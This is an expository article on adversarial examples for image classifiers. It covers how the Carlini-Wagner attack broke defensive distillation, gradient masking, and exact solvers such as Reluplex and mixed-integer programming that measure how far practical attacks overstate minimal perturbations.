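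Papernot and colleagues defined robustness as the average size of the minimal perturbation, which they measured by the number of changed pixels and estimated with the same attack. On MNIST, the estimate rose from 1.55 per cent of the image to 13.79 per cent at T = 20. But the attack could change at most 112 pixels, or 14.3 per cent of the image, and at this temperature it failed almost 99 per cent of the time. The new estimate is so close to the limit that it probably reflects the limit rather than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

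They left tests with L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method to future work. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) later reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

### Why the attacks failed

The sensitivity calculation was correct for fixed scores, but training changes them. The softmax divides the scores by 100 during training, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's scores summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer shrinks these scores.

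Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score leads by 5. The other class then has a probability of about 0.007, and a small change to the image changes that probability measurably. Multiplying every score by 100 raises the lead to 500 and lowers the probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The usual 32-bit number format can't hold a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both the probability and its gradient to zero. The distances to the decision boundary stay the same, however, because tied scores remain tied when multiplied by 100.

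L-BFGS failed because its loss uses the logarithm of the wrong class's probability. In exact arithmetic the logarithm would restore a usable gradient, but it can't once the program has rounded the probability to zero. Carlini and Wagner say that DeepFool also failed because of vanishing gradients. They must have used a version that worked on the probabilities, because multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change DeepFool's steps when it works on the scores themselves. It divides a score gap by the length of the gap's gradient, and both grow by the same factor.

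The pixel-picking attack also failed when Carlini and Wagner ran it on the scores, but for a different reason. It compares the target class's gain with the total change in all other scores, including those of classes with no chance of being predicted. It can therefore skip a pixel that would help the target because that pixel also raises the score of the least likely class, and larger scores make this problem worse. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed against distillation after dividing the scores by 100 restored its gradients.

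Carlini and Wagner had broken the defence a month earlier, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), by adapting the pixel-picking attack. They divided the scores by T before applying the softmax and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. The attack then reached the chosen label on 96.4 per cent of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average, compared with 86 per cent and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. They had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so this difference doesn't show that distillation made the network weaker.

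### The reformulated problem

The Carlini-Wagner attack is a general minimum-norm attack and needs no adjustment for distillation. Like the 2013 attack, it replaces the condition on the label with a penalty. In its L2 version it solves

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c · max(highest other score − score of the target class, 0),

with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. The penalty uses the class scores, not the probabilities, so saturation in the softmax doesn't affect it. It is positive while another class leads and drops to zero when the target class catches up. From then on, the attack gains nothing by making the network more confident in the wrong label.

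The linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 shows the difference. The origin is a distance of 2 from the boundary, and a perturbation of length t along the gradient leaves a gap of 10 − 5t. The attack therefore minimises t² + c · max(10 − 5t, 0). If c < 0.8, the solution is t = 2.5c, which falls short of the boundary. If c ≥ 0.8, the solution is exactly t = 2. The 2013 loss keeps falling beyond the boundary, so minimising it makes the perturbation too long unless c has the right value.

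On a neural network the choice of c matters more. If c is too large, the first steps reduce the penalty as fast as possible regardless of the perturbation's length, and the search may end at a distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that changes the label, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each. The 2013 method needs the largest c instead, because there c multiplies the length. In 70 per cent of cases on MNIST, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5 per cent of the one from the best c, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent. This compares only different values of c, so it does not measure the gap to the global minimal perturbation.

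The attack uses a change of variables to keep each pixel value between 0 and 1. It writes the pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, where w can be any number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays in the valid range. At w = 0 it is 0.5, and at w = 2 it is 0.98. The optimiser can then adjust w freely without having to clip pixel values.

Carlini and Wagner chose this design after testing seven losses with three ways of enforcing the pixel limits. With randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, the cross-entropy loss used in 2013 gave an average distance of 4.35, against 3.47 for the gap between scores. They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but it succeeded on every image, while three losses that used the probabilities directly succeeded on only 44 to 55 per cent. How the pixel limits were enforced mattered less. Moving pixels back into range after each step gave 3.41, slightly better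 than the change of variables.

Carlini and Wagner explain the failures by the uneven change in probabilities. Between an image and its adversarial example, the target class's score rises almost in a straight line, but its probability stays nearly flat at first and then rises sharply. The probability's slope is about half a million times steeper near the adversarial example than at the original image, so no single value of c works at both ends. These were ordinary networks, so the problem existed without distillation, which made it much worse.

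The search can still settle in a bad local minimum. Carlini and Wagner suggest restarting it from random points near the image, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. In later experiments, the attack performed poorly on some networks.

### Distances on ordinary networks

The table gives the average L2 distance to the nearest wrong class on undefended networks.

| Images | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Ratio |
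|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 | 2.8 |

Carlini and Wagner's distances are also upper bounds on the minimal distance, so DeepFool's perturbations on the CIFAR-10 network were on average at least five times as long as the minimal ones. They used their own implementation of DeepFool, and another might have found shorter perturbations. Their attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

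Carlini and Wagner say that their L2 attack, and another that minimises the number of changed pixels, find perturbations 2 to 10 times smaller than the best earlier attacks, but their tables support a range of about 1.6 to 6. A third version, for L-infinity, was only about as good as repeated small gradient-sign steps, and slightly worse in one case (0.0092 against 0.0078 for the nearest class on CIFAR-10). It could still give ImageNet photographs any chosen label by changing each colour value by at most one brightness step.

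### Distances on distilled networks

All three versions succeeded on every image against networks distilled at T = 100. The table gives the average L2 distances.

| Target class | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Hardest to reach | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

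Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, where the distances grew by 12 to 25 per cent. On CIFAR-10 they roughly doubled, a larger change than the "slightly worse" performance the paper describes. Distillation may have moved the boundary farther from the images, or the attack may have ended farther from the minimum on the distilled network. Either way, the perturbations remained tiny. A perturbation of length 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by less than three brightness steps.

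The original 2015 estimate was that distillation multiplied the smallest number of pixels an attacker must change on MNIST by almost nine. Measured with the new attack, distillation raised that number from 8.5 to 10, an increase of less than a fifth. Nearly all of the apparent gain arose because the earlier attack overestimated the minimum by more on the distilled network than on the undistilled one.

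Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST, with temperatures from 1 to 100. The old attack's success rate again fell quickly as the temperature rose. The average distance found by the new attack was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

Their last test needed no gradients from the distilled network. They replaced the 0 in the penalty with a negative number, −κ, so that the attack had to push the target's score ahead of all others by κ. They made adversarial examples this way on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on the distilled one. At κ = 40, practically all of them fooled it. κ = 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder. Like the enlarged perturbations of 2013, these perturbations are longer than minimal ones, but they show that the distilled network had adversarial examples even where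 its gradients were zero.

### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues assumed that their attack would still find close adversarial examples if there were any. They described the existing attacks as "approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model" and did not see how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence. But the attacks worked well only on ordinary networks, whose gradients point towards the boundary. Distillation changed the gradients, so the attacks' success on ordinary networks was no longer good evidence that they would work, and their failure to find a close adversarial example did not show that there was none.

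This is gradient masking, in which misleading gradients can cause an attack to miss adversarial examples that exist close to the input. Biggio and colleagues had already encountered it in their PDF tests. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a follow-up by the defence's creators, acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method. It proposes a variant that, according to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), adds a measure of uncertainty and an extra class for adversarial inputs.

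The problem was common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the nine defences it examined from that year's ICLR conference relied on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three causes. Some defences make gradients wrong or non-existent, for example through numerical instability, as in distillation. Others add randomness, so that the gradient differs each time an attacker computes it. Still others pass an image through a network many times, which can make gradients vanish or explode.

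A simple way to check an attack is to remove the limit on the perturbation's size. An attacker who may change every pixel completely can turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a network for reading ballots still classified 16 per cent of images correctly under an attack with no effective limit. The cross-entropy loss was again involved. The check can reveal a poor search, but an attack that passes may still search poorly at small distances.

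Stronger attacks don't overturn every defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Attacks designed to get around masked gradients made the robust accuracy of one defence collapse, while two defences that produced more realistic images lost only a little. Privacy researchers have also made the mistake of testing defences with fixed attacks. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that defences against reconstructing a network's training images had looked effective partly for this reason, and that simple adaptations of the attacks recovered substantially more.

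### Ensemble everything everywhere

A defence from 2024 shows that the problem persisted and that a re-evaluation can also go wrong. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) give a network four versions of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small random shifts. They also read a prediction from each layer, because an attack that fools the last layer usually leaves the earlier ones unaffected. To combine the predictions, they adjust the scores and then take the third-highest score for each class instead of the average, so that no single layer can decide the result.

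Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8/255. Without adversarial training, robust accuracy was about 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 result was about five percentage points above the best on a public leaderboard. However, the tests used only 128 images from CIFAR-10 and 512 from CIFAR-100. The researchers thought it very unlikely that their way of combining predictions accidentally masked gradients. But the noise makes every gradient partly random, and the layer that supplies the third-highest score can change during the attack.

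Jie Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, attacked the defence later that year, attributed its apparent strength to gradient masking, and reported robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that their program ran up to 20 rounds and mistakenly limited each round's change to 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore reach 160/255. One published example had a plainly visible change of 83/255, which shows that the boundary is at most 83/255 away, but not whether the network is robust at 8/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

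Fort then ran an attack that kept to the limit and measured a robust accuracy of just over 20 per cent on CIFAR-100. The 2024 paper had reported 46 per cent for a single network of this design and 48 per cent for a combination of three. By Fort's own measurement, more than half of the robustness AutoAttack had found was probably not real. Fort calls the new figure preliminary, and a stronger attack could lower it further. He also points out that his network was stronger than the demonstration version Zhang's group had attacked.

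Fort also objects that some of the successful attacks may not expose errors. He showed a lecture audience two of the altered images with a short list of possible labels. Most people saw the altered house as a road and the altered sea as a mountain, as the network did. If a change of 8/255 can alter what people see, robust accuracy at that budget counts some reasonable answers as failures. Two images and a restricted choice of labels are too little evidence to tell how often this happens.

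## Exact minimal perturbations on small networks

Even the Carlini-Wagner attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. An exact solver finds the smallest adversarial perturbation and proves, up to a stated tolerance, that none is smaller. This is feasible only for some networks, most of them small, and on those networks researchers have measured how much the perturbations found by practical attacks exceed the minimum. In the largest such test, the shortest perturbation found by a pool of seven attacks was on average 2 to 5 per cent longer than the minimum. Single attacks did much worse, and their ranking differed between the two datasets.

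### One linear problem for each pattern of units

Most of the networks in these studies use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is on when its input is positive, and passes that input on; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The network is linear within any region of images that turn on the same units. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes how to search one such region. For each incorrect class, the attacker finds the shortest perturbation that stays in the region and gives that class the same score as the correct one, then keeps the shortest of these perturbations.

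The global minimal perturbation is the shortest over all regions. Each ReLU doubles the number of possible patterns, so 100 units give 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. Many never occur for any image, but an exact solver still has to rule them out.

A network with a single input t and two ReLUs is enough to show the difficulty. The units compute

h₁ = ReLU(t + 0.2) and h₂ = ReLU(−t − 0.3),

and the correct class leads by f = 1 − h₁ − 5h₂. The original input is t = 0, where f is 0.8.

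| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Values of t | Lead f | Boundary at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | −0.2 and above | 0.8 − t | 0.8 |
| off | off | −0.3 to −0.2 | 1 | none |
| off | on | −0.3 and below | 2.5 + 5t | −0.5 |
| on | on | none | – | – |

At t = 0 the lead shrinks as t increases, so an attack that follows the gradient moves right. DeepFool's first step lands exactly on the boundary at 0.8. The nearest boundary point is at −0.5, so the attack has a quality gap of 60 per cent. As in the earlier example with one input, the slope at the starting point does not determine which boundary point is nearer.

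### What NP-completeness implies

For ReLU networks, deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Here, checking means running the network on the proposed adversarial example and measuring its distance from the original. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a method that solves every instance of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size. Guy Katz's group proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi showed that the problem remains NP-complete in the special case of adversarial attacks, whether targeted or untargeted.

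Their proof encodes 3SAT, a logic problem, as a network. The problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(A + B − 1) computes "A and B", and 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) computes "A or B". A network built from such pieces can give one label to the inputs that satisfy the formula and another to the rest. An attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would therefore solve 3SAT.

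The opposite task, proving that no adversarial example exists within the distance, is coNP-complete. A single adversarial example proves that one exists, but nobody knows a general kind of proof of absence that is short and quick to check. Marro and Lombardi also prove that finding coefficients that make a ReLU network robust, even at a single input, belongs to a class that most theorists believe is harder still. They suggest this may help explain why attackers so often break new defences.

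These worst-case results imply that no fast algorithm finds the minimal perturbation for every ReLU network, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. The search may still be easy for a particular trained network, because the proof uses specially built networks that training might never produce. Fast exact methods exist for some restricted kinds of classifier, including those that take the sign of a quadratic polynomial. The theorem also doesn't establish how close a fast attack usually comes to the minimum, which only experiments can show.

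### Repeated questions to a verifier

Katz's group built Reluplex, a program that extends the simplex method (a standard algorithm for linear constraints) to networks with ReLUs. The group tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and reported that it could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

Reluplex can only decide yes-or-no questions, such as whether any input within distance δ of an image receives a chosen wrong label. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used bisection to obtain distances from these answers. They started with zero as the lower limit and the size of a perturbation from the Carlini-Wagner attack as the upper limit, and stopped when the two were less than 0.001 apart. Each query halves the interval, lowering the upper limit if Reluplex finds an adversarial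 example and raising the lower limit if it proves that there is none. From an initial L-infinity distance of 0.042, this takes about six queries.

L1 distances took longer to compute. They are much larger numbers, so a search starting from a distance of 7.5 requires about 13 Reluplex queries. Reluplex also does not directly support absolute values, so Carlini and colleagues wrote |v| as ReLU(2v) − v, which adds a ReLU unit for each of the 784 pixels.

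The experiments used an MNIST network with 24 units in each hidden layer, about 20,000 parameters and 97 per cent accuracy, and a second version trained adversarially. Pairing each of ten digit images with its nine wrong labels gave 90 problems for each network and norm.

| Network | Norm | Problems solved | Carlini-Wagner distance | Minimal distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
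| Ordinary | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column appears to measure how much Reluplex shortened the attack's perturbation. Without the row that has only six solved problems, the column corresponds to a quality gap of about 7 to 13 per cent, close to the 6.6 to 13 per cent in the paper's conclusion. Carlini and colleagues report how many searches timed out but not how long the others took.

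Reluplex mainly solved problems where the boundary was close. On the ordinary network, the attack's average L-infinity distance was 0.042 for the 38 solved problems, compared with 0.063 for all 90. The attack may have been further from the minimum on the unsolved problems.

In many cases the error was much larger than the average, and the minimal perturbation was 30 or 40 per cent shorter than the attack's. For a 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was between 21 and 47 per cent shorter, depending on the wrong label, so the attack's worst perturbation was almost twice as long as necessary. When the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for the others too. Carlini and colleagues traced the most extreme cases to a gradient that initially led away from the nearest adversarial example, as in the network with two ReLUs. A small first step in the right direction was enough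 for the attack to reach the minimum, but random first steps did not help much.

### Did adversarial training move the boundary?

Earlier tests of adversarial training did not show whether the decision boundary had moved or the attacks had only become less effective. Carlini and colleagues compared exact minimal distances on the 35 L-infinity problems that Reluplex solved for both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network. The average distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The paper calls this an improvement of 423 per cent, but that is the ratio of the two distances, not the increase. For these 35 problems, the boundary had moved, and no future attack can undo the gain.

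The Carlini-Wagner attack alone would have given almost the same answer. Its average distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3, and its distances were about equally close to the exact minimum on both networks. With defensive distillation, by contrast, nearly all of the apparent gain came from the older attack's larger error on the distilled network.

Adversarial training increased the minimal distance on average but reduced it in seven of the 35 cases, by an average of 12.8 per cent. The 35 cases come from at most ten digits, too few to estimate how common such reductions are.

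### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed the minimum in a single optimisation. A mixed-integer linear program minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Suppose that a ReLU has input z and output h, and that z must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. With a switch a that can only be 0 or 1, four linear constraints describe the unit exactly:

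- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z, and the unit is on. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the unit is off.

In the example with two ReLUs, let t range from −1 to 1. The first unit's input, t + 0.2, then lies between −0.8 and 1.2, so its last two constraints are h₁ ≤ 1.2a₁ and h₁ ≤ t + 0.2 + 0.8(1 − a₁). The second unit has similar constraints, with a₂ as its switch. The program minimises d subject to the constraints for both units, together with −d ≤ t ≤ d and 1 − h₁ − 5h₂ ≤ 0.

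A solver first lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. This allows outputs that the real network can't produce, so the answer is a lower bound on the true minimum. The solver then fixes the switches at 0 or 1, one by one.

| Switches fixed | Smallest distance allowed |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a₂ = 0 | 0.667 |
| a₂ = 1 | 0.432 |
| a₂ = 1 and a₁ = 1 | no solution |
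| a₂ = 1 and a₁ = 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row both switches have definite values, so t = −0.5 is a feasible solution. Every perturbation with a₂ = 0 has length at least 0.667, which is more than 0.5, so the solver can discard that branch without looking at the first unit. The minimum is therefore 0.5. On a large network, most of the reduction in work comes from discarding branches this way.

Tight bounds on each unit's input reduce the solver's work further. For perturbations up to 0.1, the first unit's input lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and the second's between −0.4 and −0.2. The first unit is therefore always on and the second always off. Such units are called stable, and they don't need switches. The lead is then 0.8 − t, which is at least 0.7, so the solver can prove without branching that no perturbation of this size changes the classification.

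Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough limits with a fast method, then use a slower, more precise one only for units that might still be unstable. On a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, their program took 3.5 seconds per digit. It took about 4,600 seconds when they replaced l and u with a single symmetric limit, as several earlier programs did.

They tested the search for minimal distances on 100 digits, using two MNIST networks, one with two hidden layers of 20 units and one with three. Their program was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex in L-infinity, although they took the Reluplex times from another group's paper. They also compared the true minimum with lower bounds from faster proof methods. In L-infinity, the best of these was less than half the true distance. On these networks, there could therefore be a wide gap between a proven lower bound and an attack's distance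 even if the attack found the true minimum.

### Adversarial examples that PGD missed

The same program can determine the exact robust accuracy at a fixed budget. For the network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38 per cent of the MNIST test digits at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, and proved that the others have none. They describe this as the first exact result of its kind. The 4.38 per cent includes the 1.89 per cent that the network misclassified without perturbation. The full test took about ten hours on eight processors.

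They could then count the adversarial examples that PGD had missed. The convolutional networks in the table share one architecture, and their training minimised a proven bound on the worst-case loss. The last column leaves out digits that the network misclassified before any perturbation.

| Network | Budget | Ordinary error | Error under PGD | True error | Vulnerable digits found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
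| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |
| Fully connected, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 88% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.1, PGD overestimated the convolutional network's robust accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. At 0.4, it overestimated by almost ten points and failed to find adversarial examples for 43 per cent of the vulnerable digits.

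PGD starts at a random point within the budget and succeeds only if the gradient leads from there to an adversarial example. If the nearest adversarial example is only just within the budget, few starting points may lead to one. Tjeng and colleagues confirmed that PGD's success rate fell sharply as the minimal distance approached the budget. They point out that training could therefore produce a network that looks robust to PGD but has many adversarial examples just inside the budget.

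### Size and solving time

A network's size is a poor predictor of how long the solver takes. The number of unstable units and the number of rival classes the solver can rule out in advance matter more. These figures are averages for MNIST at a budget of 0.1.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Seconds per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained with a proven bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
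| Same architecture, adversarially trained | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Larger convolutional, trained with a proven bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| One hidden layer, trained with a different proven bound | 500 | 298 | 312 |

The network with only 500 units was the hardest for the solver. It reached its 20-minute limit on 16 per cent of the digits, so Tjeng and colleagues could only place the true adversarial error between 14 and 31 per cent. When they set to zero the smallest 80 per cent of the coefficients in the network's first layer and 25 per cent in its second, the share of unfinished digits fell to 3 per cent and the ordinary error hardly changed. But the altered network is a different classifier, so this does not settle how robust the original is.

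All the networks in the table had some form of robust training, which tends to make units stable around each image. This may also explain why Reluplex solved 81 L-infinity problems on the adversarially trained network and only 38 on the ordinary one. Carlini and colleagues looked for a reason by counting the units that switched between an image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference. But a unit can have the same state at both points and still be unstable within the region the solver has to search.

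The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested was a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 107,496 ReLUs. The solver ran out of time on only 0.31 per cent of the images at a perturbation budget of 8/255. However, the network misclassified 73 per cent of the unperturbed images.

### The UG100 dataset

Marro and Lombardi used Tjeng's program to build UG100, a much larger collection of minimal perturbations. They wanted to know whether an attack could test robustness while a classifier is in use. Their proposed defence runs an attack on every input and flags those for which it finds an adversarial example within a set distance. An attack that always overestimated the distance by 10 per cent would still work, because the user could correct for the error. They therefore measured how large the attacks' errors were and how predictable.

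UG100 covers 18 networks, nine for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, with one or two hidden layers and between 1,922 and 79,510 coefficients. Each dataset has three architectures, each with ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with pruning, which also makes ReLUs more stable. With ordinary training, the networks' accuracy is 90 to 96 per cent on MNIST but only 48 to 56 per cent on CIFAR-10.

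Marro and Lombardi attacked 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 test images on each network, using a pool of six attacks plus uniform random noise and measuring distance in the L-infinity norm. For each image, they gave the smallest successful perturbation to the exact solver as an initial upper bound. The solver had up to two hours for its main search. The whole project used about 45,000 core-hours, roughly one per combination of image and network. A faster version of the attack pool took about eight hours on a desktop computer.

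Marro and Lombardi excluded the 12 per cent of MNIST cases and 16 per cent of CIFAR-10 cases for which the solver did not prove a minimum. For one CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, they excluded 44 per cent. If the attacks also did worse on the images that were hard for the solver, the published quality gaps are too small.

In the remaining cases, the faster pool overstated the minimal distance by an average of 4.65 per cent on MNIST and 2.04 per cent on CIFAR-10. A slower pool with more computing time was about as accurate, with average errors of 4.09 per cent on MNIST and 2.21 per cent on CIFAR-10. Its error was less than one brightness step for 80 per cent of the MNIST and 98 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images.

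The table gives results for the single attacks at the slower settings. R² measures how well a straight line relates an attack's distances to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Attack | Overestimate, MNIST | Overestimate, CIFAR-10 | R², MNIST | R², CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 10.9% | 20.0% | 0.966 | 0.934 |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% | 0.975 | 0.952 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% | 0.910 | 0.926 |
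| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 509% | 0.812 | 0.174 |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Fast gradient sign | 44.4% | 31.8% | 0.761 | 0.847 |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 1,207% | 0.623 | 0.910 |
| All seven | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.992 | 0.997 |

The basic iterative method applies the fast gradient sign method repeatedly in small steps. At these settings it succeeded on only 92 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, so its figure for that dataset excludes the images on which it failed. Marro and Lombardi ran PGD, the fast gradient sign method and the other fixed-budget attacks with many budgets to find the smallest that worked.

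DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but worse than four others on MNIST. The Brendel-Bethge attack overstated the distance by 18.5 per cent on MNIST and by a factor of about six on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, the same attack's error on CIFAR-10 was only 51 per cent, so more computing time can make a badly tuned attack worse. Testing an attack on only one of these datasets could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about how it would do on the other.

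The pool of attacks did better than the best single attack because different attacks failed on different images. Three attacks did nearly as well as the full pool. PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Brendel-Bethge together overstated the distance by 4.7 per cent on MNIST, and PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool together overstated it by 2.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. Adding the fast gradient sign method and random noise did not change the result.

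The pool's error also depended on the network, ranging from 0.3 to 8.8 per cent. It was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training for all six architectures. On one MNIST architecture it rose from 4.5 to 8.8 per cent, which would make the gain from adversarial training look about 4 per cent larger than it was. This error is small compared with the fourfold gain Carlini and colleagues measured.

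With R² above 0.99, a straight-line correction can remove most of the pool's average error, but it is less reliable for the worst cases. Marro and Lombardi calibrated upper limits meant to hold for 99 per cent of images, but on one adversarially trained MNIST network the limits held for only about 90 per cent of held-out images. Calibration also requires true distances, which nobody has for a large network.

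### Estimates with a guaranteed error

Some methods only estimate the minimum but bound the error. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) replaces the continuous space of images with a grid and looks for the nearest grid point with a different label. If that point is at distance d′ and the grid has cell size s, the true minimum lies between d′ − s/2 and d′.

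This holds only if the grid is fine enough that the label cannot change unnoticed between grid points. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 at a grid point, and the lead can shrink by at most 20 per unit of distance. The label then cannot change within a distance of 0.1, so cells of size 0.2 are small enough, and the estimate is at most 0.1 too high. But the condition must hold at every grid point in the region, and the lead is small near the boundary, so the grid may have to be very fine. Even with only 11 values per pixel, a grid for MNIST has 11⁷⁸⁴ points.

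In 2022, Brau and colleagues proposed two faster ways to estimate the L2 distance to the decision boundary and derived a bound on the estimation error for images close enough to the boundary. For these images, the estimate and its error bound together give a lower bound on the distance.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed that year, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers ran all the verifiers on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to fix their settings before they saw the final test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, held in Lisbon,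 which again compared the verifiers' speed and scalability.

Each problem in the competition consists of a network and a property to prove or refute. Solving one is equivalent to completing a single query of the kind that Carlini and colleagues ran with Reluplex, but finding a minimal distance, which some researchers call the critical epsilon, takes a series of queries. The queries also tend to become harder as the distance grows, because more units become unstable. A verifier that can certify a network at small distances may therefore be unable to find its minimal distances.

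### From small networks to large ones

Solvers still can't find the minimal perturbation for most networks used in practice. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) says that mixed-integer programming takes too much computation for large networks with ordinary training. It is therefore unclear whether a gap of a few per cent between an attack's result and the exact minimum on a small network is any guide to the gap on a large one.

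The UG100 results show no simple relation between network size and error. On MNIST, the largest architecture had the smallest errors, 1.5 to 2.5 per cent, while two architectures with about 3,000 coefficients had errors of 3.4 to 8.8 per cent. But the large network is fully connected and the small ones are convolutional, so the difference may have nothing to do with size. None of the 18 networks is deep, so UG100 provides no evidence about networks with dozens of layers.

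DeepFool's results on CIFAR-10 show that an attack that finds nearly minimal perturbations on one set of networks may not do so on another, even with the same images. Its perturbations were 6 per cent longer than the minimum on the UG100 networks, but on the network that Carlini and Wagner used in 2016 they were on average at least five times as long as the minimum. The second comparison used L2 instead of L-infinity and a different implementation, so the size of the network may not be the cause.

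Carlini and colleagues argue that small networks can still be useful for testing defences. They say that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably also fail on a small one, where an exact solver would reveal the failure. If they are right, success on a small network is some evidence that the defence also works on a large one, though they accept that their proof guarantees nothing at a larger scale. However, the argument holds only if small problems are no easier to defend, and MNIST may well be easier, since most of its pixels are black or white.

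PGD missed 43 per cent of the vulnerable digits on a network with fewer than 5,000 ReLUs, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness even on a small network and an easy dataset. On larger networks, researchers can only compare attacks with each other. The 2019 paper on linear regions compared established attacks with one that searches the regions one after another, and concluded that the established attacks had overestimated robustness.

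## SuperDeepFool and the test of DeepFool's solutions

Exact solvers can't handle most large networks, but researchers can still show that a perturbation is not minimal. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, including one of DeepFool's creators, applied two such tests to DeepFool's perturbations, which failed both tests on modern networks. The researchers then added one step to the algorithm and called the result SuperDeepFool. On ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, it found perturbations about a third as long as DeepFool's with less than twice as many gradient computations.

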